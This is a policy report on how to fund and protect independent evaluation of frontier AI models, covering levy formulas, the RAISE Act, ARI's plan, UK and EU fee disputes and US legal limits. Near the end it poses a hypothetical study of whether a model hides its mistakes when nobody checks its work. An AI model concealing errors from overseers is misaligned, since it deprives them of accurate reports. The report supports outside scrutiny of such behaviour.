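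Nobody has shown that testing costs double when a developer doubles its number of data centres, so a fund that grows with data centres could end up with more money than qualified assessors could use. This may have happened with the British gambling levy, which was also set by choosing a rate rather than a budget.

Most of the design is meant to address conflicts of interest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in models, and they would have to rotate after a set period with the same company. A protected channel would let them report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

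To start the fund, the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by enlarging the AI Safety Fund. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent administration, but the Forum has since taken over that role from Meridian.

### Why voluntary payment is a weak point

The plan's main practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on a law, so the companies could begin next month if they agreed. But without a law, any of them could also stop paying. A company that disliked an assessment could announce that it was reviewing its contribution, and the fund's managers would have to decide whether to soften the next report or lose perhaps a fifth of their income.

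A $20 million contribution would be tiny for a company that spends $40 billion on AI infrastructure, so companies would rarely leave the fund to save money. A report that delayed a product could cost a company far more, so it would be most likely to leave just after the fund had worked as intended. The accounting firms that in 2000 stopped paying for special reviews of their own conduct could also have afforded them.

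The small size of the payment also discourages companies from leaving the fund, because a company that left over such a modest sum would look as though it had something to hide, particularly if its competitors stayed. That pressure is strongest while the public is paying attention, and it would disappear if several companies left together. The proposed sanctions for retaliation have the same weakness, because a voluntary fund can threaten a company with little more than bad publicity.

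Koivula and Tlaie's main example comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. The example supports the idea that companies can organise their own inspections before a law compels them. But the association's members also got insurance they needed in return for letting inspectors in, while AI developers would get only an assessment, at least at first.

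The paper acknowledges this and calls for insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that accept credible assessments. It concedes that insurers would struggle to price risks that could affect many countries at once, and argues that strong liability laws would also be necessary. That weakens the case for the fund as a quick alternative to legislation, because companies' incentives to stay in it would depend partly on legislation.

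Collecting money in advance would help more immediately. If each company paid five years' contributions into a trust at the start, a company could leave without hurting the fund until the trust ran out. It could still refuse to give assessors its next model. Koivula and Tlaie call for "sufficient access" through secure test environments and encrypted methods of analysis, but these also need the developer's cooperation.

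### Fees that pass through a regulator

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a federal law that would make testing compulsory. Its August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover companies that have begun to train a model with at least 10^26 calculations and have spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework that met federal standards, and examiners would check whether it complied.

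The government would do all the examining at first, because ARI believes no healthy market of independent private verifiers exists yet. Private firms could take over some of the work later, one type of risk at a time, if the regulator found enough capable firms.

| Phase | Who checks that a developer follows its framework | Who chooses the private verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government examiners | No private verifier takes part |
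| Two | Government examiners and one accredited verifier | The developer |
| Three | Two accredited verifiers, with some government examinations | The developer chooses one and the government the other |

Developers would pay for the private examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. This should make it difficult for a developer to withhold a fee after an unwelcome finding. The verifier would still be partly tied to the developer, because in the second phase the developer would choose which firm got the work.

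ARI has other safeguards against a lenient verifier. If two assessments of the same developer differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. In the third phase, a developer that picked a lenient firm would risk embarrassment when that firm's assessment was compared with the one from the firm the government had assigned. This is somewhat like Gujarat's back-checks, but two honest teams may still disagree about a model. It therefore makes sense to penalize only bad faith, even though it is hard to prove.

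The plan also caps the share of a verifier's revenue that may come from one developer, with the cap depending on the size of the market. Such a cap is hard to meet in a small market. A verifier with only five clients must get at least 20 per cent of its revenue from one of them. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would need at least seven clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers that want to hire it. It could look for work in other industries, but the reason to hire it is its specialist knowledge of frontier models.

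ARI explains in detail how to pay private verifiers, who might never be needed, but is less specific about funding the government's own examiners. It wants the examiners to have "dedicated funding" but doesn't propose a levy, an appropriation or any other source. This is a serious gap because they would do all the work in the first phase and remain in place permanently.

### Compulsory audits, and who hires the auditor

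Some states have moved towards outside audits without creating a pooled fund. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits of developers' compliance with safety rules, The Paypers reports. New York may follow with a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

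PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that the audits would be annual and that fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even if it had little revenue yet. If the bill also required these developers to share DIGIT's costs, slightly more companies would pay the charge.

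Licensing auditors does not determine who hires them. If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement is client-pays even though the law requires the audit. Many of Gujarat's officially certified pollution auditors reported false readings when the plants they audited hired them.

New York could avoid this fairly easily, because the RAISE Act already lets the department bill developers. DIGIT could assign a licensed auditor to each company, pay the auditor a fixed rate and add the cost to the company's assessment. If five audits cost $2 million each, the total bill would double to about $20 million. The developers would have to pay for the audits anyway, so they would mainly lose the power to choose the auditor.

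### The missing payment for researchers

None of these three schemes would use a levy to pay for outside researchers' access to closed models. The RAISE Act's charge is compulsory but pays for supervision. The AI Assessment Fund would pay assessors from voluntary contributions, and ARI's fees would go to verifiers who check compliance with federal standards. A university group that met the security requirements might win work from the AI Assessment Fund, but a doctoral student with a new question about how models deceive users could not apply to any of the schemes.

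The difference affects what gets studied. An assessor or verifier starts with a list of known risks and reports whether the developer has dealt with them. Researchers also look for problems that nobody has listed, and they develop some of the methods that assessors later use. ARI's plan relies on independent safety research to inform federal standards but doesn't provide the money or access needed to produce it.

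New York could fill the gap most quickly by amending section 1428 to add research access to the costs that developers must cover. Harris told legislators that other state bodies received some of the department's assessment revenue, so there is a precedent for passing money on. Adding $20 million a year for an intermediary would bring the total to about $30 million, or roughly $6 million each if five developers split it equally.

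The amendment would also have to require developers to give access to researchers the intermediary approves. Otherwise the state would collect money for access that companies could still refuse. DIGIT can recommend such changes in its first annual report, due in 2028, but legislators already working on a second RAISE Act don't have to wait for it.

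## How would a levy on frontier developers be calculated, and is it lawful?

New York's RAISE Act leaves open how to divide the cost of supervision among large developers. The same developer could owe nothing, a modest share or the full amount, depending on whether the state compares companies by profit, revenue or spending. A legislature also has to write the levy so that courts will uphold it, and technology companies are already challenging two similar fees in Europe.

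### Dividing a fixed budget

A levy that starts from a budget usually works like this:

a firm's bill = (budget − other income) × (its base ÷ the sum of all firms' bases).

The base is the quantity the law uses to compare payers. The PCAOB's fee follows this formula, with a company's market value as the base. Other income might include fees from researchers or money left over from an earlier year.

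Suppose an access intermediary needs $100 million, has no other income and can bill three invented developers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| AI capital spending | $20 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit | None (a loss) | $15 billion | None (a loss) |
| Bill by revenue | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Bill by capital spending | $20 million | $60 million | $20 million |
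| Bill by profit | $0 | $100 million | $0 |

If the intermediary earned $10 million from researchers' fees, every bill would fall by a tenth. Changing the base would change each developer's share of the levy but not the total, so in any consultation A and C would argue for a levy based on profit and B for one based on revenue.

A company of this size could afford any of these bills. Even if B paid everything, the bill would be a third of one per cent of its revenue. But $60 million or $100 million a year is enough to pay for a long lawsuit over the definition of the base.

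### Revenue, capital spending, profit or computing power

Revenue has practical advantages as a basis for the levy, because auditors already check it and a company has revenue even when it makes a loss. In the example, each developer pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

It is hard to decide which revenue to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising and also uses its Gemini models in its search engine. If the levy counted all of Google's revenue, Google would pay most of the bill and a specialist such as Anthropic very little. If the levy counted only AI revenue, Google would have to estimate how much of its search advertising revenue comes from Gemini, and it would have an incentive to estimate low. A company that sells only access to its models couldn't lower its bill this way.

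Capital spending is closer to the activity that worries people, since it pays for the data centres that train and run the models. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent is an operating cost. A levy on capital spending could therefore fall on the cloud companies rather than the developers, unless the law also counted rented computing.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a contribution of 0.05 per cent of AI capital spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At 0.05 per cent, that would raise about $362 million, almost exactly the PCAOB's budget for the year. The true yield from these four would be lower, because some of the money goes on warehouses, ordinary cloud services and other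 things unrelated to AI development. The figure also leaves out other developers.

Profit is a poor basis for a levy on this industry, even though it looks fair. A developer can train some of the most capable models in the world while losing money for years, and it would owe nothing during that time. Large groups can also shift profits between subsidiaries, so the law would have to count the whole group's profit.

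The law could also divide the levy among developers according to training compute, the number of calculations each uses to train its models. This would charge developers for the training that makes outside study necessary. But developers rarely publish the number, and an outsider would struggle to check it without records from the data centre. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with far fewer calculations.

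Training compute also varies a great deal from year to year. Suppose A and C each use 2 × 10^26 calculations and B uses 6 × 10^26. They would pay $20 million, $20 million and $60 million. If one very large training run raised B's total to 20 × 10^26 the next year, B's bill would rise to about $83 million, while A and C would pay about $8 million each even though their compute had not changed. Averaging compute over three years would reduce these swings, but it would keep charging a company that had stopped training.

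Compute is better suited to determining who pays the levy than how much each developer owes. A legislature could use it to identify frontier developers, as New York does, and then charge them in proportion to their revenue from general-purpose AI. It would still have to decide how much of Google's search advertising revenue to count, but regulators have some experience with revenue that a company earns from several products at once.

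### Thresholds, newcomers and caps

A threshold spares small companies but creates a jump in the bill for a company that reaches it. If the levy started at $500 million of revenue, a fourth developer, D, would owe nothing on $499 million but about $498,000 on $500 million, because it would then have $0.5 billion of the group's $100.5 billion in revenue. That is only 0.1 per cent of D's revenue, but D might still delay a sale until January to avoid it.

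The legislature could remove the jump by subtracting $500 million from every payer's base. D's bill would then start at zero and rise gradually as D grew. C's bill would fall from $10 million to about $9.6 million, and A's would rise slightly. The law would also have to add affiliates together, as New York's does, or a developer could split its business among several companies that each stayed below the threshold.

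A revenue threshold misses a newcomer that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but hasn't started selling it. The bill for a second RAISE Act would cover such a company based on its spending. It is less clear whether the company should pay the full levy. The levy would take money from a company with no sales, but the intermediary may need to arrange as much research on its model as on an established competitor's.

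Legislators may also want to cap each company's share, so that no one company supplies most of an intermediary's income. Suppose nobody in the three-company example may pay more than 40 per cent of the total. A's revenue-based bill falls from $60 million to $40 million. Dividing the remaining $60 million between B and C by revenue would give B a bill of $45 million, so B also reaches the cap and pays $40 million. C has to cover the last $20 million, so a rule meant to limit the largest developer's influence doubles the smallest developer's bill. To avoid this, the law could cap bills and cover the shortfall from general taxation, though that would require an appropriation.

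### Britain's online safety fee

Britain's Online Safety Act makes large online services pay what it costs Ofcom, the media regulator, to supervise them. The fees must cover Ofcom's annual cost but not exceed it, according to the government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom applies the formula above as a rate. It divides that cost by the payers' combined "qualifying worldwide revenue", and each payer owes the resulting percentage of its own revenue, as Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains.

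Under the Online Safety Act, a provider has to pay a fee if its qualifying revenue is at least £250 million, unless it earned less than £10 million from British users. As technology secretary, Kendall (2025) accepted Ofcom's recommendation on the threshold in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* and repeated Parliament's view that companies earning money from online services should cover the cost of regulating them. The £10 million exemption lets a large foreign company start a small British business without immediately joining the fee system.

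Ofcom expected the rate to be between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent, Mondaq reports, so a company with £10 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £2 million to £3 million. Ofcom set the final tariff for 2026/27 after processing the companies' figures and sent the first invoices in October 2026. The 0.1 per cent rate in the invented AI example is more than three times the top of Ofcom's expected range because the cost falls on only three developers, whereas over 40 providers sent Ofcom notifications for the first year.

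The British rules show one way to handle mixed revenue. Qualifying revenue comes only from the parts of a service where people can encounter other users' posts, search results or pornography. If a company earned some income that it wouldn't have earned without those parts, Ofcom considers it reasonable to count at least a share of that income. The company splits the income using a "just and reasonable" method, such as one based on page views or time spent on each part, and explains its choice. Applied to a levy on frontier developers, the same test would count some of Google's search advertising revenue if Google would have sold less advertising without Gemini.

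This takes a lot of paperwork. Ofcom generally expects a spreadsheet, a commentary and a reconciliation with the company's published accounts, and a senior manager has to vouch for the evidence. In the first year, some providers left out recommended information or didn't explain why they had departed from Ofcom's guidance, so Ofcom had to send formal requests for more. An AI levy would have fewer payers to check, but several would have complicated businesses.

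Another difficulty is that the fee for 2026/27 uses revenue from 2024. The gap matters little in a settled industry, but a frontier developer can grow enormously in two years. If A, B and C had earned $40 billion, $20 billion and $2 billion two years earlier, C would now owe about $3 million instead of $10 million, and A and B would pay the difference. Billing provisionally and correcting the amount later, as New York's financial regulator does for virtual-currency firms, would be fairer to the slower-growing companies.

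Meta has asked the High Court in London to reject Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to calculate fees and fines. The hearing began on 13 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta challenges UK online safety watchdog*. Meta says Ofcom exceeded its powers by defining qualifying revenue as broadly as possible, and wants fees and fines to be based on the regulated services in the UK. Ofcom says its approach is proportionate.

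Meta has more at stake in the fines than in the fees. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, so a switch to British revenue would greatly reduce Meta's maximum. The fees have to cover the same cost whichever revenue Ofcom uses, so winning would lower Meta's fee only if Meta earned a smaller share of its revenue in Britain than the average payer does. If it earned a larger share there, its fee would rise.

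### The European Union's fee, and why a court annulled it

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, and the European Commission charges the companies behind them for its supervision. Under its fee regulation on Eurlexa, the Commission estimates next year's cost, divides it by the number of services on its list of these services, and adjusts each one's share for its number of active users in the EU and the days it spent on the list. Each company pays at most 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the previous year.

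Because of the cap, a company's fee depends partly on whether it made a profit, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). Meta told Insurance Journal (2025) that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have, and that the rest pay more as a result. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta has a financial interest in the matter, but its objection is sound, since a loss-making company can need as much supervision as a profitable one.

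With the same cap, a levy on the three invented developers would raise too little. A and C made losses, so they would pay nothing. B made a profit of $15 billion, so it would pay at most $7.5 million. The intermediary would be $92.5 million short, with no other payers to cover the gap. The Commission can still collect its money because its list had 24 services at the end of 2025, some owned by very profitable companies.

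Meta and TikTok won their cases on 10 September 2025 over a different part of the calculation, how the Commission counted users. The platforms had reported their own numbers, but had used different methods, and some had claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore estimated every platform's users with a common method, using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It set out the method in an annex to the decision it sent to each company.

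In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted most of this. The Commission could use the same method for every company and didn't have to rely on the companies' own figures, because the fee depends more on how a service compares with the others than on its exact number of users. But the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out its detailed method in a delegated act. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament or the EU's governments can object before it takes effect, whereas a method set out in an annex to an individual decision avoids that scrutiny.

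The existing delegated act only listed possible sources for the user numbers, including "any other information available". The court held that this was too vague for an essential part of the fee. The Commission argued that a detailed method might need updating every year, but the court was not persuaded. It annulled the decision without ruling on TikTok's other complaints, including one about the part of the law that contains the profit cap.

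The court kept TikTok's fee in force, with no immediate refund, until the Commission corrected the procedure, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. It made a parallel ruling on the fee for Facebook and Instagram, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025).

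By the end of March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, so the 12 months had not begun. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists these two cases and nine more over the 2024 and 2025 fees, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Some of the new cases contest the Commission's user numbers and its use of profits across a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

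Despite the litigation, every company paid its 2025 fee on time, and the Commission raised €54.8 million to cover its work in 2026. But an American court could block collection of a levy while a case continued. New York could reduce that risk by putting its formula in a public regulation before it sends the first bill. The European ruling doesn't bind American courts, but a "pro rata" levy with no stated base is open to a similar complaint.

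The Commission's accounts also show that a new supervisor's costs are hard to forecast. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 and spent €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will credit the €15.7 million surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027. An access intermediary would probably also hire later than planned, so the law should let it start with a small budget and return any surplus the following year.

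### When payers leave

If the budget is fixed, each developer that leaves raises the bills of those that remain. If A stopped developing frontier models, a levy based on revenue would raise B's bill from $30 million to $75 million and C's from $10 million to $25 million. With thousands of payers, the loss of one would hardly change the others' bills.

Something similar has happened more slowly to Australia's financial advisers. The country's financial regulator, ASIC, charges advice businesses for the cost of overseeing them. For the 2025–26 financial year, it estimated the charge at A$1,500 per licence holder plus A$3,037 per adviser, according to Professional Planner's *ASIC levy rises again as advisers hit with $600 increase*. Australia had about 28,000 advisers at the start of 2019, just before the final report of a public inquiry into financial misconduct, but only 15,023 when ASIC published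 the estimate. If 28,000 advisers had shared the total from the per-adviser charge, each would have owed about A$1,630.

Departures explain only part of the increase. The charge per adviser fell from A$2,818 in 2022–23 to A$2,398 in 2024–25, then rose by 27 per cent in a single year. ASIC's spending also affects the charge, and enforcement makes up about half of the latest estimate. Some of it funds action against people who give advice without a licence. The advisers' association argues that others benefit from that work and should help to pay for it. Developers of closed models would have a similar complaint if their levy also funded research on models that anyone can download.

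The government froze the charge at its 2018–19 level for two years because enforcement costs were rising while the number of advisers fell. The freeze protected advisers temporarily but did not address either trend.

A second Australian levy compensates customers when a financial firm can't, and the law limits what advisers as a group normally pay to A$20 million a year. In 2025–26 the cost exceeded that limit by A$47.3 million, and the minister spread a special levy over several parts of the financial industry, including the advisers. An AI levy would have no related industries to share a shortfall unless the law named some, such as cloud companies or large business users of AI. The law could instead let the budget shrink when a major payer left, or require a reserve large enough to cover a year without that payer.

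### What Congress would have to authorise

A federal agency couldn't impose a levy for research access on its own authority. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a charge of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on cable television systems to recover its costs. The Commission relied on a general law that let agencies charge for their services. The Court said that a fee normally pays for a benefit to the person who requests it, such as a licence, whereas a tax can pay for things that benefit the public. It read the law as allowing only charges for value to the recipient, so that it didn't have to decide whether Congress had given away its power to tax.

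Research access would mostly benefit researchers and the public, so a charge on developers would look more like a tax than a fee. Congress would have to authorise it specifically.

If Congress did so, it would matter much less whether the levy was called a fee or a tax. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a pipeline company argued that a charge funding federal safety regulation was really a tax, and that Congress had to give an agency stricter instructions for a tax than for other matters. The Court unanimously held that its usual test applies to taxes too. That test requires Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Court found that Congress had done more than that. The law specified who would pay and what the money was for. It let the transport secretary divide the bill by miles of pipeline, the volume carried over those miles, revenue or a combination,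 and it capped the total at 105 per cent of the money Congress had appropriated for the programme.

The US Supreme Court applied the same test to a much larger charge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC calculates the percentage every quarter by comparing the fund's expected costs with the companies' expected revenue, much as Ofcom does. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress should have set a maximum rate or sum. The Court held by six votes to three that the law's instruction to raise what was "sufficient" for the programme set both a minimum and a maximum.

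The Court also accepted the role of the private company that runs the fund, because the company makes recommendations and calculations but the FCC makes the final decisions. An AI intermediary could likewise propose its own budget if a public agency approved it. If the intermediary alone decided how much developers owed, they could challenge the levy with the argument Alpine Securities used against FINRA, that a private body exercising public power needs government supervision.

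These decisions favour a levy whose law names the payers, the base, the research services to be funded and the process for approving the budget. A law that only told an agency to charge developers "to promote AI safety" would be much easier to challenge. Three justices dissented in 2025, so a vague law would also be at risk if the Court became stricter.

Congress wouldn't have to renew the money every year. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), lenders challenged the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that a law meets this requirement if it identifies a source of public money and what the agency may spend it on. The President's power to dismiss a body's leaders,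 which was the issue in the PCAOB's *Free Enterprise Fund* case, is a separate question.

That ruling protects standing funding from a constitutional challenge, but Congress can still reduce it. In July 2025, Congress cut the basis of the bureau's funding limit from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses.

### Can a developer refuse to pay for its critics?

The First Amendment is probably the most serious legal obstacle to a research levy. It limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they oppose, and some researchers supported by the levy would publish findings that a payer's model is dangerous.

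In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company that wanted to tell customers its own brand was better refused to pay a compulsory charge that mostly funded advertising for mushrooms in general. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the company because advertising was the main purpose of the scheme. Four years earlier, the Court had allowed a similar charge on fruit growers, where advertising was only one part of a broad system regulating how they sold their crops.

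*Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) involved a charge of $1 on each head of cattle, which paid for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some ranchers objected, but this time the government won, also by six votes to three. Congress had set the general message and the agriculture secretary could reject any advertisement, so the Court treated the campaign as the government's own speech. People can't refuse to pay for government speech just because they disagree with it, whether the money comes from general taxes or from a charge on one industry.

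Under *Johanns*, the levy would be safest in court if officials approved each publication, but then the intermediary's research could not be considered independent. If scientists instead chose the projects and published without permission, as they do at the Health Effects Institute, it would be hard to call their papers government speech.

The tobacco industry is the closest comparison. In 1988, California's voters approved a cigarette tax that put part of the money towards health education and research on tobacco. Tobacco companies later sued over state advertisements that attacked them, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco v. Shewry* (2005). A state can therefore tax a product and use the proceeds to criticise its makers. But the court relied on California's control of the advertisements, so the decision offers less support for using a levy to fund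 independent research papers.

An intermediary could look for support in *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), in which students at the University of Wisconsin objected to a compulsory fee that helped fund political groups. The Supreme Court allowed the fee provided the university distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint. Judges may not extend this decision about a university to an industry levy, but it is still a good reason to choose projects on scientific merit and describe them neutrally. A call for studies of how often models give accurate instructions for making weapons would be easier to defend than a call for evidence that closed models are dangerous.

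The safest design would limit what the levy pays for. It could cover vetting, secure facilities and time on the models, while universities, charities or taxes paid researchers' salaries. The charge would then look like part of a product inspection system, with any resulting papers a side effect. A developer could still object that it was subsidising its critics, but the fruit growers' case would help the government if the levy were part of a wider set of safety rules. The Supreme Court hasn't decided a case quite like this, so a legislature should expect a lawsuit and prepare for the possibility of losing part of the scheme.

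### State levies and the federal challenge

The rules on delegation and appropriations that the Supreme Court applied to the telephone fund and the consumer bureau limit Congress, not states such as New York. A state levy must still comply with the state's own constitution and the First Amendment, and it must not unfairly burden interstate commerce.

In *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), the Supreme Court said that a state may tax interstate business if the activity has a substantial connection with the state and if the tax is fairly apportioned, doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce and is fairly related to the services the state provides. Courts treat some regulatory fees differently from taxes, but a developer would probably raise the same fairness objections to a fee. If New York based its levy on worldwide revenue and every other state did the same, a developer operating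 nationwide would owe fifty levies on the same income. A levy based on revenue earned in New York would be easier to defend, but the state would have to decide whether to count what a New York company pays for a model used by a programmer in Ohio.

The federal government is a more immediate opponent. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order lists two likely arguments: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, and that existing federal rules override it. States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money under the order.

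An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The commerce argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. That case gives some support to a state charge on developers that sell models to the state's residents, but less to a rule controlling how a company trains a model in another state for customers elsewhere.

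Congress could end the argument by passing a law that overrides the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill, but a later Congress may decide differently, particularly if it offers a federal system in exchange. Such a law might let states keep taxing AI companies but cancel the duties that the tax was supposed to fund. New York could then still lawfully bill developers, but it would have no supervision to charge for and no power to make them open their models to researchers.

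## Would a levy make an access intermediary independent of developers?

A developer that owes a levy can't punish an intermediary by refusing to pay. But the developer still runs the computers that hold the model, and it can still lobby whoever approves the intermediary's budget. A hypothetical study that a developer wants to stop helps show how much a levy would change.

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a developer's newest model hides its mistakes when nobody is checking its work. The developer sells the model for unsupervised work and is preparing to go public. The team needs to read the model's activations and to use the same version for two months. An intermediary with a budget of $20 million a year supports 50 studies at an average cost of $400,000. Its scientific reviewers approve the team's study, and the developer finds out.

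### What the developer can do about the money

If the developer provides access in kind, it can end the study by closing an account, without criticising the proposal or giving a reason. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks researchers face when they probe a model. A team that knows this may choose a safer question from the start.

Under a client-pays model, the developer can decline to renew the intermediary's contract. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, whose staff will assess Anthropic from inside the company, is a current example. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, while non-profit evaluators in the pilots under discussion would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, so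 Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if it wrote an unwelcome report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

In a voluntary pool like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, five developers might each give $4 million. If one of them left because it objected to a $400,000 study, the intermediary would lose ten times the study's cost. The developer wouldn't need to threaten to leave, because the intermediary's manager could work out the potential loss.

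If the intermediary charged researchers, the developer would have no payment to withhold. But the university team would need a $400,000 grant just to cover the intermediary's costs, and a fee that high would exclude students and most small groups. Rival developers might be among the customers who could afford it, and a rival would gladly pay for this particular study. If one did, even a sound result would look like part of a commercial dispute.

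To influence an intermediary funded by an appropriation, a developer has to persuade politicians or officials. That may not be hard if the body is new. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that the US AI Safety Institute had only $10 million and that the government repurposed it within eighteen months of creating it. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, CAISI still tests models and has added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Wallsten's claim that its mission changed from safety to deregulation is too strong. But these agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to give CAISI access even though taxpayers fund it.

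Wallsten prefers an irrevocable endowment, a gift that the donor can't take back. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta first put $130 million into a trust to cover six years, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The trust holds the board members' contracts, and ending a contract requires the trustees' agreement. This protects members from dismissal after a decision Meta dislikes. But the trust spends its capital, so the board can't continue unless Meta adds more.

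A permanent endowment would spend only its investment returns. At a 4 per cent annual return, it would need $500 million to produce $20 million a year, so each of the five developers would have to give $100 million at the start. Donors who give that much usually want a say in the rules.

Under a statutory levy, the developer owes its $4 million whether or not the study goes ahead. It can ask for a smaller budget next year, but that is slower and more public than closing an account.

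| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | Who sets the sum | Who is priced out | How fast funding grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-kind access | The developer, at any time | The developer | Researchers who need money for staff or equipment | As fast as the developer chooses |
| Client-pays | The developer, when the contract ends | The developer and the intermediary | Researchers whose questions no developer will pay for | With developers' demand for testing |
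| Voluntary pool | Each developer, for its own share | The contributors | Nobody directly, but a withdrawal means fewer grants | With AI spending, if contributors keep to a formula |
| Fees charged to researchers | The researchers | The intermediary | Students and small groups | With the number of paying applicants |
| Appropriation | The legislature | The legislature | Nobody | With each budget vote |
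| Endowment | Nobody, once the donors have paid | The donors | Nobody | With investment returns |
| Statutory levy | The legislature, or an agency that approves the budget | The legislature or that agency | Possibly small developers | With the industry if the law sets a rate, or with approved costs if it sets a budget |

### Five payers that also hold the models

Five developers paying equal shares would each supply 20 per cent of the intermediary's income and keep a fifth of any saving from a smaller budget, whereas each of the PCAOB's thousands of payers has little to gain from a cut. The developers would also share an interest in fewer embarrassing studies, and several of them already meet through the Frontier Model Forum. Each would supply a larger share of the intermediary's income than Washington Mutual supplied of its supervisor's, although developers could not switch to a rival body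 if there were a single compulsory intermediary.

Developers' control of the models is a greater problem for an intermediary's independence than the source of its funding. The Health Effects Institute can buy a diesel engine, and a tobacco researcher can buy cigarettes. Drug companies control their trial data, but the FDA won't approve a drug without that data. In the United States, a frontier developer can refuse a researcher access to its model's internals and keep selling the model.

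In the example, the developer pays its levy on time and says it welcomes the study. It then spends six weeks reviewing the security of the university's computers and another month objecting to one member of the team. The lawyers take two more months to agree on a contract. By then the developer has released a new model and retired the one the team wanted to study, so it can say any result describes an old product.

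It could also narrow the study by providing prompts and replies but no activations. The team might then show that the model failed to report its mistakes, but would struggle to tell whether the model had internally registered them, which is the most embarrassing question.

An outsider can't easily tell whether the developer has good reasons to be careful or wants to bury the study, because it might send the intermediary the same letter in either case. Hurel and colleagues describe real risks, including model theft and credentials that remain active after a test has ended. Charnock and colleagues add that wider access could strain a developer's staff, although they consider leaks unlikely and think technical controls can probably reduce these risks.

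*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) found that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for any access deeper than an ordinary user's, and sometimes for funding. A levy would replace the developers' funding, but evaluators would still depend on their goodwill for deeper access.

Developers also bargain over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over embedded evaluators' publications in the autumn of 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

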